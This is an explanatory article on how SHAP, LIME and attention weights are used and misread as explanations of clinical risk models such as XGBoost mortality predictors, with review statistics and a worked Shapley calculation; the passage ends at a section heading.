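# SHAP, LIME and attention weights as explanations of clinical prediction models

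## Clinical prediction models and what an explanation of one should tell us

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient to calculate the probability that the patient has a condition or will have some outcome. Doctors use these probabilities to decide whether to order tests, start a treatment or watch the patient more closely. The Framingham score for cardiovascular disease and the FRAX tool for fractures are well-known examples. Thousands of new models appear every year, according to the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), the current guideline for reporting them.

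Older models are mostly short equations. Many newer ones are built with machine learning, which fits a much more flexible rule to past records. These are called black-box models because the path from the inputs to the probability is too complex for a person to follow. A model is readable if its form shows how each input affects the prediction, as a short score does.

Researchers who publish a black-box model often add a chart meant to explain it. Most of the charts discussed here are produced with SHAP, LIME or attention weights. SHAP divides one prediction among the model's inputs and gives each a number for its share. LIME fits a simple model to the black-box model's predictions for inputs similar to one patient's and reports the simple model's coefficients. Attention weights are numbers inside some neural networks that set how much each element of the input, such as a visit or a word,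 counts in a weighted sum.

### How three kinds of model reach a prediction

Clinical prediction models often predict death in hospital. Karim, Kim and Jeong (2026), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients*, used the records of 51,598 adults who had spent at least 24 hours in intensive care at one Boston hospital. About 10% of them (5,339) died later in the same hospital stay. The inputs, or features, came from heart rate, respiratory rate, temperature and three blood pressure readings. For each of these six measurements, the team computed the mean, spread, minimum, maximum, first value and last value over the first day. They added age, age squared, sex, and heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure, for about 40 features in all.

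The simplest of their five models was a logistic regression. It multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient, adds the products to a constant, and converts the total into a probability, p. The total is the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). A risk of 10% has odds of 1 to 9 and a log-odds of about −2.2, and a risk of 50% has a log-odds of 0. Adding 0.7 to the log-odds roughly doubles the odds, which raises a 10% risk to about 18% and a 50% risk to about 67%. Many SHAP charts use the log-odds scale, so bars of the same length can represent different changes in percentage points.

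A decision tree replaces the sum with a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the mean respiratory rate was above 22 or whether the patient is over 75. Each chain ends in a leaf that holds a risk, and anyone can retrace the steps. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, recalls showing Colorado judges a tree about delays in criminal trials. One split separated District N from the rest, and on the way out Breiman heard a judge say that the people in District N had always been slow. Breiman grades single trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, but also reports that removing 2–3% of the training data could produce quite a different tree with almost the same error. This instability matters to anyone who reads a tree as the truth about a disease.

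A random forest replaces the single tree with many trees to improve accuracy. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) sets out the method. The software draws a random sample of patients with replacement and grows a tree on it, choosing each question from a small random set of features. It repeats this many times and combines the trees' votes. Because the trees differ, their mistakes partly cancel. On one breast cancer data set in Breiman's essay, a single tree misclassified 5.9% of cases and a forest 2.9%. The forest in the intensive care study had 200 trees, each up to 20 questions deep. The predicted risk is the share of trees that vote for death or, in most current software, the average of the trees' probabilities.

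XGBoost also combines trees but grows them in sequence. It gives every leaf a positive or negative score and adds up the scores of the leaves that a patient reaches, one leaf per tree (Chen and Guestrin, 2016). Each new tree reduces the error left by the earlier ones, and a shrinkage factor limits the influence of any one tree. For an outcome such as death, the total is again a log-odds. If a model starts at −2.2 and its leaf scores for one patient add up to +0.9, the total is −1.3, a risk of about 21%. Karim and colleagues used 300 trees, each at most five questions deep.

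Any one of these trees would fit on a page or a wall, but the full models are hard to follow, and Breiman gave forests an F for interpretability. Retracing one patient's prediction can take up to 4,000 comparisons in the forest and 1,500 in the XGBoost model. Respiratory rate appears in many trees, with different cut-offs and after different earlier comparisons, so its effect on one patient's prediction depends on that patient's age, blood pressure and other inputs. A late tree in XGBoost also corrects the trees before it, so it has no clinical meaning on its own.

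A neural network is built from layers of weighted sums. The first layer computes many weighted sums of the features and passes each through a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The next layer does the same with the results, and a final sum gives the log-odds of death. Training gradually adjusts all the weights to bring the predictions closer to the recorded outcomes. Nobody has to choose features beforehand, so the input can be the entire record. Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, took this approach with 216,221 hospital stays, including the free-text notes. For one woman with metastatic breast cancer, the input contained 175,639 data points. The model estimated her risk of death at 19.9%, and she died ten days after admission.

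Some recent networks estimate a patient's risk by simulation. They treat the record as a sequence of events and learn to predict the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) describes such networks with up to 1 billion adjustable weights, trained on 115 billion medical events. In *Autoregressive EHR Foundation Models with Multimodal Inputs* (2026), the risk of death in intensive care is the share of 20 simulated futures that end in death. This estimate can only move in steps of 5 percentage points, and it also varies by chance. If the long-run share is 20%, estimates from batches of 20 have a standard deviation of about 9 points. Explaining such a prediction means explaining a frequency across random runs, which is partly noise.

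Researchers usually compare models by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the intensive care study, XGBoost scored 0.803, the random forest 0.795 and logistic regression 0.728. People usually cite gaps like this to justify black-box models, and Breiman advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works. But logistic regression does not represent all readable models well, so the comparison does not settle how much accuracy researchers must give up to use a readable model. AUROC also depends only on the order of the risks, so dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave it unchanged, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point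 out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*.

### One patient or the whole model

A local explanation concerns a single prediction, and a global explanation summarises a model's behaviour over many patients. Karim and colleagues published both for their XGBoost model. Their local charts show which features raised or lowered the output for each of two patients. Their global ranking orders features by the average size of their SHAP values across patients, ignoring the sign. Mean respiratory rate came first at 0.35 and age second at 0.27.

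This kind of average can hide differences between patients. Suppose one feature shifts every patient's output by 0.1, while another shifts the output by 1.0 for one patient in ten and does not affect the rest. The two features tie in the global ranking, but the second matters ten times as much as the first for the patients it affects.

Explanations also differ in where their numbers come from. SHAP and LIME are post-hoc methods, which analysts apply to a model after training. In their general form, they need no access to the model's internals because they only alter its inputs and record its outputs. A network with attention, by contrast, computes its attention weights as part of making each prediction. The coefficients of a logistic regression are also part of the model, and the equation that contains them is both the model and its explanation.

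Some researchers have given attention weights the same standing as those coefficients. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, instead list attention weights among post-hoc methods and keep the label "intrinsic" for regressions, decision trees and rule lists. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on models that process text, are stricter and treat built-in interpretability as a claim that somebody has to verify for any model. That seems the safer rule for attention, since a weight is one quantity in a long calculation and later layers can amplify or cancel its effect.

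### Faithfulness and plausibility

Such a check should establish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg separate this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. As an example of plausibility without faithfulness, they describe a second program that learns from human-written explanations to produce text about a model's decisions. In a hospital, such a program might write that a patient is at high risk because of falling blood pressure and a fast pulse. Doctors would find this convincing even if the model had relied on which ward the patient was in.

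An accurate explanation can also look absurd to a clinician. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a risk model that had learned to predict a lower risk of complications for patients with asthma, because these patients typically receive more aggressive care. A chart showing asthma as protective would describe that model correctly, and it would be more useful than a plausible-looking chart because it would expose a dangerous rule.

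Published examples are often harder to classify. For the woman with breast cancer, Rajkomar and colleagues highlighted the parts of her record that carried the most weight, including fluid and infection around the lungs, antibiotics, and a nursing score for pressure ulcers. The team produced these highlights with separate networks, each trained on one type of data for demonstration. Their high plausibility is therefore weak evidence about how a model that combines all the data estimates risk.

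Asking clinicians whether an explanation looks right cannot establish whether it is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions shown with highlighted words and would make fewer mistakes, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

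A short explanation of a complex model cannot be completely faithful. A chart with ten bars cannot show everything in 1,500 comparisons, and Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare*, accept that any simple explanation of such a model is to some extent unfaithful. Counterexamples to a method are therefore easy to find and prove little. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather researchers measure how faithful a method is, for which models and for which inputs. For a clinical model, this means testing the explanation on that model and the kind of patient in question, since a good result on other models or patients may not apply.

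### Four questions about one chart

In a small example from Padmanabhan and colleagues, the average risk is 10% and one patient's risk is 15%. SHAP attributes +2 percentage points of the difference to age, +4 to blood pressure and −1 to current medications. People ask at least four questions about a chart like this, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

An engineer checking the model wants to know which features it used. The numbers in the chart, called attributions, try to show this by assigning each feature a share of the prediction. Experiments on the model can test whether the attributions are right, for example by removing the features with the largest attributions and seeing whether the output changes. These tests don't need patient outcomes, because an explanation can be faithful to the model even if the model is wrong about every patient.

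A doctor may instead want to know what would change the output, which can't be read from the +4. Suppose the model adds risk whenever systolic pressure is below 90, and this patient's pressure is 80. Raising it to 88 would change nothing, but raising it to 91 would remove the whole effect. Finding this out requires changing the input and running the model again, while keeping related features consistent. In the intensive care model, systolic pressure enters through six summary features and through the ratio of heart rate to pressure. Changing only the minimum may create an impossible patient, whose minimum pressure is above the mean.

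The causes of an illness lie in patients' bodies and their treatment, and a model's behaviour cannot establish them. Randomised trials can, as can observational studies that account for other differences between patients. In *An attention based deep learning model of clinical events* (2019), Kaji, Zech and colleagues trained networks to predict sepsis, heart attacks and the use of an antibiotic in intensive care. The attention maps appeared to highlight proxies for clinicians' decisions. If a doctor orders a test because a patient looks ill, the order predicts illness well but does not cause it. Karim and colleagues also warn against interpreting their SHAP patterns as causal.

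Clinicians at the bedside usually need to know whether to trust a particular prediction. The evidence for that comes mostly from the outcomes of earlier patients. If a model gives a group of patients a risk of 15%, about 15 in 100 of them should go on to have the outcome. This property, called calibration, should hold in the hospital where the model is used. Van Calster and colleagues add that good calibration and a high AUROC do not show that a model is worth using, because that depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm. For example, with an alarm at a predicted risk of 50%, the XGBoost model from Boston flagged 9% of the patients who died in the test data. Lowering the threshold to 10% raised this to 73%, but about three of every four alarms were then for patients who survived.

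An explanation can still give a reason to distrust a particular prediction, for example when the largest bar belongs to a mistyped temperature, but only if the reader checks the value behind the bar. In the intensive care data, most of the systolic pressure features were missing for about one patient in nine, and the software filled the gaps with the median of the training patients. Minimum systolic pressure ranked fourth in the global SHAP list. For patients missing that value, its bar would show the effect of the substituted median rather than a measurement.

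## How published clinical studies use the three tools

The intensive care study by Karim and colleagues follows a sequence common to many clinical papers. Researchers train several models on the same patients, keep the one with the best AUROC and run SHAP on it. They report a ranking of the features, often with a chart for one or two patients, and some teams also put the model online as a calculator. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, a guide from 2026, sets out much the same order, with SHAP or LIME after the choice of the best model, although it also bases that choice on calibration and clinical usefulness.

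### One study from start to finish

In *Development and external validation of an explainable machine learning model*, Xu, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a model to predict death in hospital among intensive care patients with heart failure. They used the records of 18,526 patients in MIMIC-IV, a research database from the same Boston hospital that Karim and colleagues studied. About 16% of the patients (2,986) died.

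The team started with 21 candidate features and ran two automatic selection methods, which kept 16 and 11 of them. Both methods kept nine features: age, heart rate, systolic blood pressure, white blood cell count, prothrombin time (how long blood takes to clot), blood urea nitrogen (a waste product that the kidneys normally clear), glucose, haemoglobin and potassium. Only one method kept creatinine, a standard blood test of kidney function, so it was left out of the final model and cannot appear in the SHAP ranking, even though patients who died had clearly higher values than survivors.

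Xu and colleagues then compared five models by cross-validation, which tests each model on patients left out of its training. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.704, the random forest 0.698 and logistic regression 0.694. The other two models scored lower. XGBoost ordered about one more pair of patients in 100 correctly than logistic regression did, and the 95% confidence intervals for their AUROCs largely overlap (0.682–0.726 and 0.671–0.717). The team also weighed calibration and other measures before choosing XGBoost over logistic regression, which would have given them a readable model with nine coefficients.

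Further tuning raised the XGBoost model's AUROC to 0.712. Two established severity scores, SOFA (0.761) and APS III (0.754), did better on the same patients. Both scores add up points for abnormal findings, so a doctor can see where a total comes from without the SHAP analysis that the XGBoost model needed. They also use measurements that the nine-feature model lacks, such as the patient's level of consciousness, and Xu and colleagues present their model as a supplement to them.

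In one study, SHAP ranked blood urea nitrogen first, followed by age and white cell count, with potassium last. A separate chart covers one patient who survived. Blood pressure, urea nitrogen, heart rate, white cells and clotting time raised this patient's predicted risk, while younger age and higher haemoglobin partly offset them. The chart starts from an expected value of 0.104, but its scale is unclear. The value would mean a risk of 10.4% if it is a probability, well below the 16% of patients who died, or about 53% if it is in log-odds. *Development and validation of a prognostic prediction model for elderly patients*, a 2026 study of sepsis with kidney injury, avoids this ambiguity by stating that all its SHAP values are log-odds. It includes charts for one low-risk and one high-risk patient.

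Xu and colleagues also tested their model on 314 patients from a hospital in Changzhou, China, where its AUROC was 0.877. They warn against reading this as better performance, because only 36 of these patients died and the two groups differed in many ways. The SHAP ranking comes from the Boston patients alone, and prothrombin time could well rank differently in Changzhou, where the times were shorter and varied less. The study also presents a web calculator that takes the nine values and returns a risk, a risk category and a SHAP explanation for the patient.

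Other recent papers differ mainly in the disease they study. Chen (2026) compared five algorithms for predicting survival without recurrence after breast cancer surgery, chose a version of XGBoost and ranked its features with SHAP. *Development and validation of an explainable XGBoost model for early mortality prediction*, a 2026 study of children with sepsis, justifies adding SHAP on the grounds that clinicians may be reluctant to accept a model they cannot interpret directly.

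The best-performing model is often only slightly ahead of the others. In Karim and colleagues' study, XGBoost's AUROC was only 0.002 higher than that of CatBoost and 0.005 higher than that of LightGBM, both similar methods. Such a small difference can determine which model readers see explained, and models with nearly equal AUROCs may rely on their features in different ways.

### From one operating-theatre system to 76 studies

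Prescience, a system developed at the University of Washington, applied SHAP to anaesthesia in 2018, a year after Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced the method. Both also worked on Prescience, which estimated a patient's risk of hypoxaemia, a shortage of oxygen in the blood, during general anaesthesia. The team trained it on minute-by-minute records from more than 50,000 operations. Anaesthetists predicted hypoxaemia better when Prescience showed them the current risk and the factors that contributed to it. Because they saw both together, the improvement cannot be credited to the explanation alone.

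The University of Washington's *Prescience interpretable machine learning system for predicting complications during surgery* (2018) reported that the team still planned to refine the system before hospitals used it in operating theatres. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, Wang, Song and Wang (2026) found no prospective trial that compared patients' outcomes around surgery when predictions were given with and without explanations.

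Prescience was designed for a doctor watching one patient, but most of the studies that followed used SHAP to summarise a model for journal readers. Caterson, Lewin and Williamson (2024) reviewed this work up to June 2023 in *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research*, keeping 76 of the 3,220 publications they screened. Each study had to use tabular health records and explain a machine learning model with a post-hoc method that works on any type of model. These criteria excluded studies of images, genetics and free text, as well as studies whose only explanation was attention weights.

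SHAP appeared in 63 of the 76 publications (83%) and LIME in 8 (11%). Fifteen used partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. These counts come from the review's table of methods; its abstract and text give slightly different numbers for the less common methods. The review excluded studies with no explanation or with only a readable model, so the 83% does not measure SHAP's share of all clinical machine learning.

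Most teams tried several models, including XGBoost in 51 publications and random forests in 50. AUROC was the usual performance measure, reported in 70. The review also lists sensitivity and precision but no measure of calibration, so many of these explanations may be of models whose predicted risks nobody had checked against outcomes.

Of the 63 publications that used SHAP, only 30 showed values for individual patients. The other 33 gave summaries, typically a bar chart of the average size of each feature's SHAP values or a plot with one dot per patient for each feature. Some teams also ranked features by an older method, which measures how much worse a model performs after shuffling one feature's values among patients. The two rankings often differed, and the teams seldom commented on the difference.

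Caterson and colleagues found only one publication using SHAP or LIME that reported the tool's settings, a study of girls with suspected early puberty. LIME's results depend on how quickly the weight given to an artificial patient falls with distance from the real one. SHAP values can depend on the sample of patients used to calculate them. Without these details, readers cannot reproduce the chart from the article.

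Checks on the explanations were also rare. Six publications fitted a simple model to a black-box model's predictions across all patients, but only one measured how closely the two matched. In that publication, the simple model accounted for 68% of the variation in one black-box model's predictions and 57% in another's. A different team found that SHAP and LIME gave similar explanations and took this as a sign of stability. Caterson and colleagues reply that this agreement is expected because, in practice, SHAP values are calculated with the LIME method. How much the agreement means therefore depends on the version of SHAP. Their point applies to KernelSHAP, a general-purpose version that fits a weighted linear model much as LIME does, but not to TreeSHAP, the version for tree models that Xu and colleagues used.

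### Why later reviews report such different shares

Reviews from 2025 and 2026 differ widely on how common these tools are. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) found some form of explanation in 64 of 75 studies of sepsis in intensive care. SHAP was the most common, usually presented as a ranking of features for the whole model. Only a minority of the studies provided a calculator, code or a usable model. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (Suleiman, Garba and colleagues, 2026) found an explicit explanation method in only 16 of 169 studies.

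Other reviews cover broader subjects. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2026) found explanations in 61 of 121 studies. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* (Estrella, Capdevila and colleagues, 2026) found them in 22 of 65 studies of exercise, diet, sleep and stress. Two more reviews included only studies that used an explanation method. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Abbas, Jeong and Lee, 2025) covered 62 such studies, and *Explainable AI in healthcare* (2026) covered 36 in imaging, diagnosis and rehabilitation.

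| Review | Subject | Studies | With an explanation | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caterson and colleagues | Health records in table form | 76 | 76 (required) | 63 | 8 |
| Abbas and colleagues | Decision support | 62 | 62 (required) | Most common; no count | No count |
| *Explainable AI in healthcare* | Imaging, diagnosis, rehabilitation | 36 | 36 (required) | About 21 | About 11 |
| Mazza and colleagues | Sepsis in intensive care | 75 | 64 | Most common; no count | No count |
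| Estrella and colleagues | Lifestyle data | 65 | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| Zaidi and colleagues | Palliative care | 121 | 61 | 9 | 1 |
| Suleiman and colleagues | Chronic kidney disease | 169 | 16 | 7 | 2 |

Much of the variation in reported SHAP use comes from the reviews' rules for including studies. SHAP appeared in 32% of the lifestyle studies that Estrella and colleagues reviewed, but in 95% of the ones that used an explanation method. If they had included only studies that used such a method, as Caterson and colleagues did, they would have reported 95%.

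The number of studies that count as explaining their models also depends on how a review defines an explanation. Zaidi and colleagues included any ranking of features, which accounts for 45 of their 121 studies, and readable models such as logistic regression and decision trees. If they had counted only SHAP, LIME, attention, partial dependence plots and counterfactuals (which show what change in the inputs would alter a prediction), at most 15 studies would have qualified.

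The low figure for kidney disease is harder to account for. One possible reason is a strict definition of what counts as an explanation. Thirty-four of the kidney studies used logistic regression and 24 used decision trees, and many of these might have counted under the palliative care review's rules. The choice of models may also play a part. Neural networks were the largest group in the kidney studies, while XGBoost and similar methods were the main models in 44 of the 75 sepsis studies. The use of one public data set of 400 cases in 60 of the kidney studies, often to compare the accuracy of algorithms, is a less likely reason. In the review's own lists, 8 of these 60 studies used an explanation method (13%), compared with 8 of the other 109 (7%).

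Sixty-nine of the 75 sepsis studies used some version of MIMIC, the Boston database. Many of their SHAP rankings put age and lactate near the top, but some of this agreement may reflect overlapping groups of patients rather than independent evidence.

*How does the model make predictions?* (2023) is the broadest of these reviews, covering 450 medical uses of machine learning. A large fraction had no explanation, and SHAP was the most common method among those that explained models of tabular data. None of the reviews measures SHAP's share of all clinical prediction models.

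### Why SHAP is more common than LIME

Caterson and colleagues note that authors seldom justify their choice of SHAP, so the reasons for its lead are partly inferred. Convenience is probably one reason. *How does the model make predictions?* concludes that researchers use explanation methods mainly when doing so takes little effort, and free software makes SHAP easy to add to a finished model. Xu and colleagues, for example, used a ready-made tool from the shap package for Python.

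Calculating SHAP values directly means considering every combination of known and unknown features. Nine features give 512 combinations, but the roughly 40 features in Karim and colleagues' model give more than a trillion. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to avoid going through the combinations one by one. This makes SHAP fast enough to be practical for XGBoost and random forests, the models that clinical researchers try most often. Mazza and colleagues suggest that compatibility with SHAP is in turn one reason for the popularity of XGBoost and similar methods.

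SHAP can explain both a single patient's prediction and the model's behavior across a whole cohort. Researchers can use the values that explain individual patients to rank features for the whole model, or plot them against a feature's values to show a trend. LIME in its basic form explains one prediction at a time. More than half of the SHAP publications in Caterson and colleagues' review showed no individual patient, so a method without a cohort ranking would not have given those researchers the chart they wanted.

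Wang and colleagues add that LIME's instability may have discouraged researchers from using it, because a new random sample can change the explanation of the same prediction. None of these reasons is evidence that SHAP describes clinical models more faithfully. The gap is smaller in *Explainable AI in healthcare*, where about 11 studies used LIME and about 21 used SHAP. Many of those studies involved images, where TreeSHAP's speed on decision trees helps little, and many used more than one method.

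### Where attention weights appear instead

Attention weights exist only in neural networks built to use them, so XGBoost models have none. Abbas and colleagues found attention mainly in models of sequences and text, such as patient histories, heart tracings and clinical notes. For images, researchers more often used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the regions that most influenced a network's output.

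Wang and colleagues describe attention in anaesthesia models that use brain waves or the history of drug infusions as input. One network predicted the bispectral index, a score from 0 to 100 for how deeply a patient is anaesthetised. It gave slow brain waves more weight when it predicted deep anaesthesia. This fits what is known about the brain under anaesthetics, so the weights are plausible, but it does not test whether they are faithful to how the network makes its predictions.

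How often attention weights are available depends on which models a field uses. Of the 70 studies in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, another 2026 review, 18 used recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and sometimes include attention, and 7 used transformers, which are built around attention. In the sepsis review, deep learning was the main approach in only 6 of 75 studies. Zaidi and colleagues found just one study in 121 that displayed attention weights.

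## Computing and reading SHAP values for a patient

The bars in a SHAP chart come from a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) used it to divide a prediction among a model's features. Other researchers had already done this, but Lundberg and Lee named the method SHAP and showed that LIME and several other methods produce explanations of the same additive form.

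### The formula applied to three risk factors

Suppose a model calculates the risk of death from high lactate (L), old age (A) and low blood pressure (B). Each feature is 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not:

Risk = 0.10 + 0.20L + 0.10A + 0.30LB

The last term adds 30 percentage points when a patient has both high lactate and low blood pressure. Low blood pressure alone adds nothing. The patient in this example has all three factors and a risk of 70%, while the reference patient has none and a risk of 10%. SHAP divides the 60-point difference among the three features.

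To do so, the software runs the model on mixtures of the two patients. A coalition is a set of features that keep the patient's values, while all the others take the reference patient's values. Three features give eight coalitions:

| Features with the patient's values | Model's risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| L | 0.30 |
| A | 0.20 |
| B | 0.10 |
| L and A | 0.40 |
| L and B | 0.60 |
| A and B | 0.20 |
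| L, A and B | 0.70 |

Real analyses usually average over many reference patients, and the choice of those patients can change the result. The SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the SHAP value of feature i, n is the number of features, and S is a coalition of |S| features that does not contain feature i. The model's output is v(S) for that coalition and v(S ∪ {i}) after feature i joins. Σ means adding up the results for every such S. An exclamation mark after a number means the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to that number, so 3! is 6, and 0! is 1 by definition. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before feature i.

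Blood pressure can be added to four coalitions. Adding it to the empty coalition (weight 1/3) or to age alone (1/6) doesn't change the prediction. Adding it to lactate alone (1/6) or to lactate and age (1/3) raises the prediction by 0.30. Its SHAP value is therefore 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. This is the same as averaging over the six possible orders, since blood pressure comes after lactate in half of them and raises the prediction by 0.30 only in those.

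Lactate adds 0.20 when it comes before blood pressure and 0.50 when it comes after, which averages 0.35. Age adds 0.10 in every order. The three SHAP values sum to 0.60, which is 0.70 minus 0.10.

### Why this formula and not another

The Shapley formula is the only one that has all four of the following properties. Efficiency means that the values add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. Symmetry means that two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same value. The null player property means that a feature that never changes the output gets a value of zero. Additivity means that if a model is a sum of parts, a feature's value for the model is the sum of its values for the parts.

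These properties give the answer above without the table. Lactate gets all of the 0.20L term, and age gets all of the 0.10A term. Lactate and blood pressure have identical roles in the 0.30LB term, so each gets 0.15, while age is a null player in that term and gets nothing from it.

Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula using a property called consistency. If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every coalition, the feature's SHAP value must not fall. In both derivations, the formula is unique only after the analyst has decided how to fill in the features outside a coalition. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe this choice as often the most consequential one in Shapley-based methods.

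The equal split of the interaction is a rule for sharing credit, and the average can hide large differences between the orders in which factors are added. In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) trained a random forest on Titanic passenger data and explained its prediction that a two-year-old boy in second class had a 96% chance of survival. When they added his ticket class before his age, class lowered the chance by 6.6 percentage points. When they added it after his age, class raised the chance by 48 points. The SHAP value for class, which is the average across orders, was +24 points. They recommend drawing the range across orders on each bar. For low blood pressure in the three-factor example, that range would run from 0 to 0.30.

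### What happens when one feature changes

If treatment corrected the patient's low blood pressure, the model's risk would fall by 30 percentage points, from 0.70 to 0.40, because the interaction term would disappear. A doctor who sees the SHAP value of 0.15 may expect a fall of only 15 points. Correcting lactate alone would lower the risk by 50 points, although its SHAP value is 0.35. Only age has a SHAP value equal to the effect of changing it, because age does not interact with anything. These are changes in the model's output, and whether treatment would help the patient is a separate, causal question.

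Even the sign of a SHAP value can mislead readers about what would happen if a feature changed. Lundberg and Lee tested people's intuitions with a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only one of fever or cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, each symptom has a SHAP value of +1, yet removing the fever would raise the score from 2 to 5. People's explanations of this and a second simple example agreed better with SHAP than with the other methods tested. This is evidence that SHAP divides credit in a way people find fair, but not that its values predict the effect of changing a feature.

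### How KernelSHAP estimates the values

The number of coalitions doubles with each added feature, so a kidney disease model with 333 features has about 10¹⁰⁰, far too many to evaluate one by one.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses a sample of coalitions instead of all of them. For each one, the software keeps the patient's values for the features in the coalition, fills in the remaining features from the reference data and runs the model. It then fits a linear equation that predicts the model's output from which features kept the patient's values. The equation's coefficients are the estimated SHAP values.

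KernelSHAP differs from LIME in its weights, which give the exact Shapley values when the sample includes every coalition. A coalition with k of the n features gets the weight (n − 1) / [C × k × (n − k)], where C is the number of coalitions of that size. With 40 features, a coalition of one feature gets about 35 billion times the weight of a coalition of 20. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, so the equation must match the baseline and the patient's prediction exactly.

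In the three-factor example, the fitted equation is 0.10 + 0.35L + 0.10A + 0.15B. It matches the model for four of the eight coalitions and is 15 percentage points too high for the other four. For a patient with high lactate and old age but normal blood pressure, it gives 0.55, while the model gives 0.40. The doctor makes the same error by reading the 0.15 as the effect of correcting the blood pressure.

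Because KernelSHAP uses random sampling, its values vary from run to run unless the sample is large. In *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), Lundberg, Erion and colleagues estimated that sampling methods would need almost two days of processor time to produce low-noise explanations for the 10,745 patient visits in their kidney disease data.

### How TreeSHAP gets exact values quickly

The original form of TreeSHAP, the main algorithm in Lundberg and colleagues' paper, needs no separate reference patients. When a tree splits on a feature in the coalition, the algorithm follows the patient's branch. When the tree splits on any other feature, the algorithm follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the number of training patients who took it.

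A small tree can represent the interaction term 0.30LB. It splits on lactate first and then, if lactate is high, on blood pressure. Suppose 40% of the training patients had high lactate and half of those had low blood pressure. The four coalition values are then 0.06 for no features, 0.15 for lactate, 0.12 for blood pressure and 0.30 for both. The formula gives 0.135 for lactate and 0.105 for blood pressure, whereas comparing the patient with one reference patient gave 0.15 for each. Both results are exact, but they differ because the two calculations fill in the missing features differently.

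TreeSHAP is fast because a leaf depends only on the features along the path to it. In the XGBoost model that Karim and colleagues built for intensive care, a path has at most five questions, so at least 35 of the roughly 40 features are irrelevant to any given leaf. TreeSHAP goes down each tree once, tracking the share of coalitions that would reach each branch. It tracks coalitions of different sizes separately because the formula weights them differently. Additivity then lets it sum the results across all the trees.

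The fast algorithm's computation grows with the number of trees times the number of leaves per tree times the square of the depth. For 300 trees with up to 32 leaves and a depth of five, that comes to 240,000, compared with about 4 × 10¹⁷ for the slow algorithm, which goes through every coalition. Lundberg and colleagues checked the fast algorithm against the slow one on thousands of random models with fewer than 15 features.

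TreeSHAP also has an interventional version that uses reference patients. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) calls the original "Conditional TreeSHAP" to distinguish the two. According to the SHAP documentation, the default is the interventional version if the analyst supplies background data. Otherwise, it is the original version, which uses the training counts. Two analysts can therefore run TreeSHAP on the same model and patient and report different SHAP values, so they should state which version they used.

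The software also offers a faster approximation that uses only one order, from the top of the tree down. In the small tree above, it would give lactate 0.09 and blood pressure 0.15, which reverses their ranking. According to the SHAP documentation, this option puts too much weight on questions lower in the tree.

### Log-odds and percentage points

For XGBoost, SHAP software normally divides up the log-odds. For random forests from the Python package scikit-learn, it divides up the probability. A bar of 0.3 is therefore a large effect for a random forest (30 percentage points) but a modest one for XGBoost.

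On the log-odds scale, a bar of +1 raises a risk of 5% to 12.5% but a risk of 50% to 73%, so analysts cannot convert the bars to percentage points one at a time. Suppose a chart starts at −2.2, a risk of 10%, and has bars of +1.2 for lactate, +0.8 for blood pressure and +0.2 for age. The total is 0, a risk of 50%. Adding lactate first raises the risk from 10% to 27%, or 17 points. Adding it last raises the risk from 23% to 50%, or 27 points. An analyst who wants percentage points can have the software compute SHAP values for the probability itself, which currently requires the interventional version.

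The baseline needs similar care because it is an average of log-odds. If one reference patient has a risk of 1% and another 50%, their average risk is 25.5%, but their average log-odds is −2.3, which converts to a risk of 9%.

A quick check is to add the baseline and all the bars, convert the total to a probability if necessary, and compare it with the model's prediction. A mismatch points to an error such as the wrong patient, model or scale. The check does not test whether the total is divided correctly among the features, since in the Titanic example the contributions from each ordering also added up to the prediction.

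### Waterfall plots

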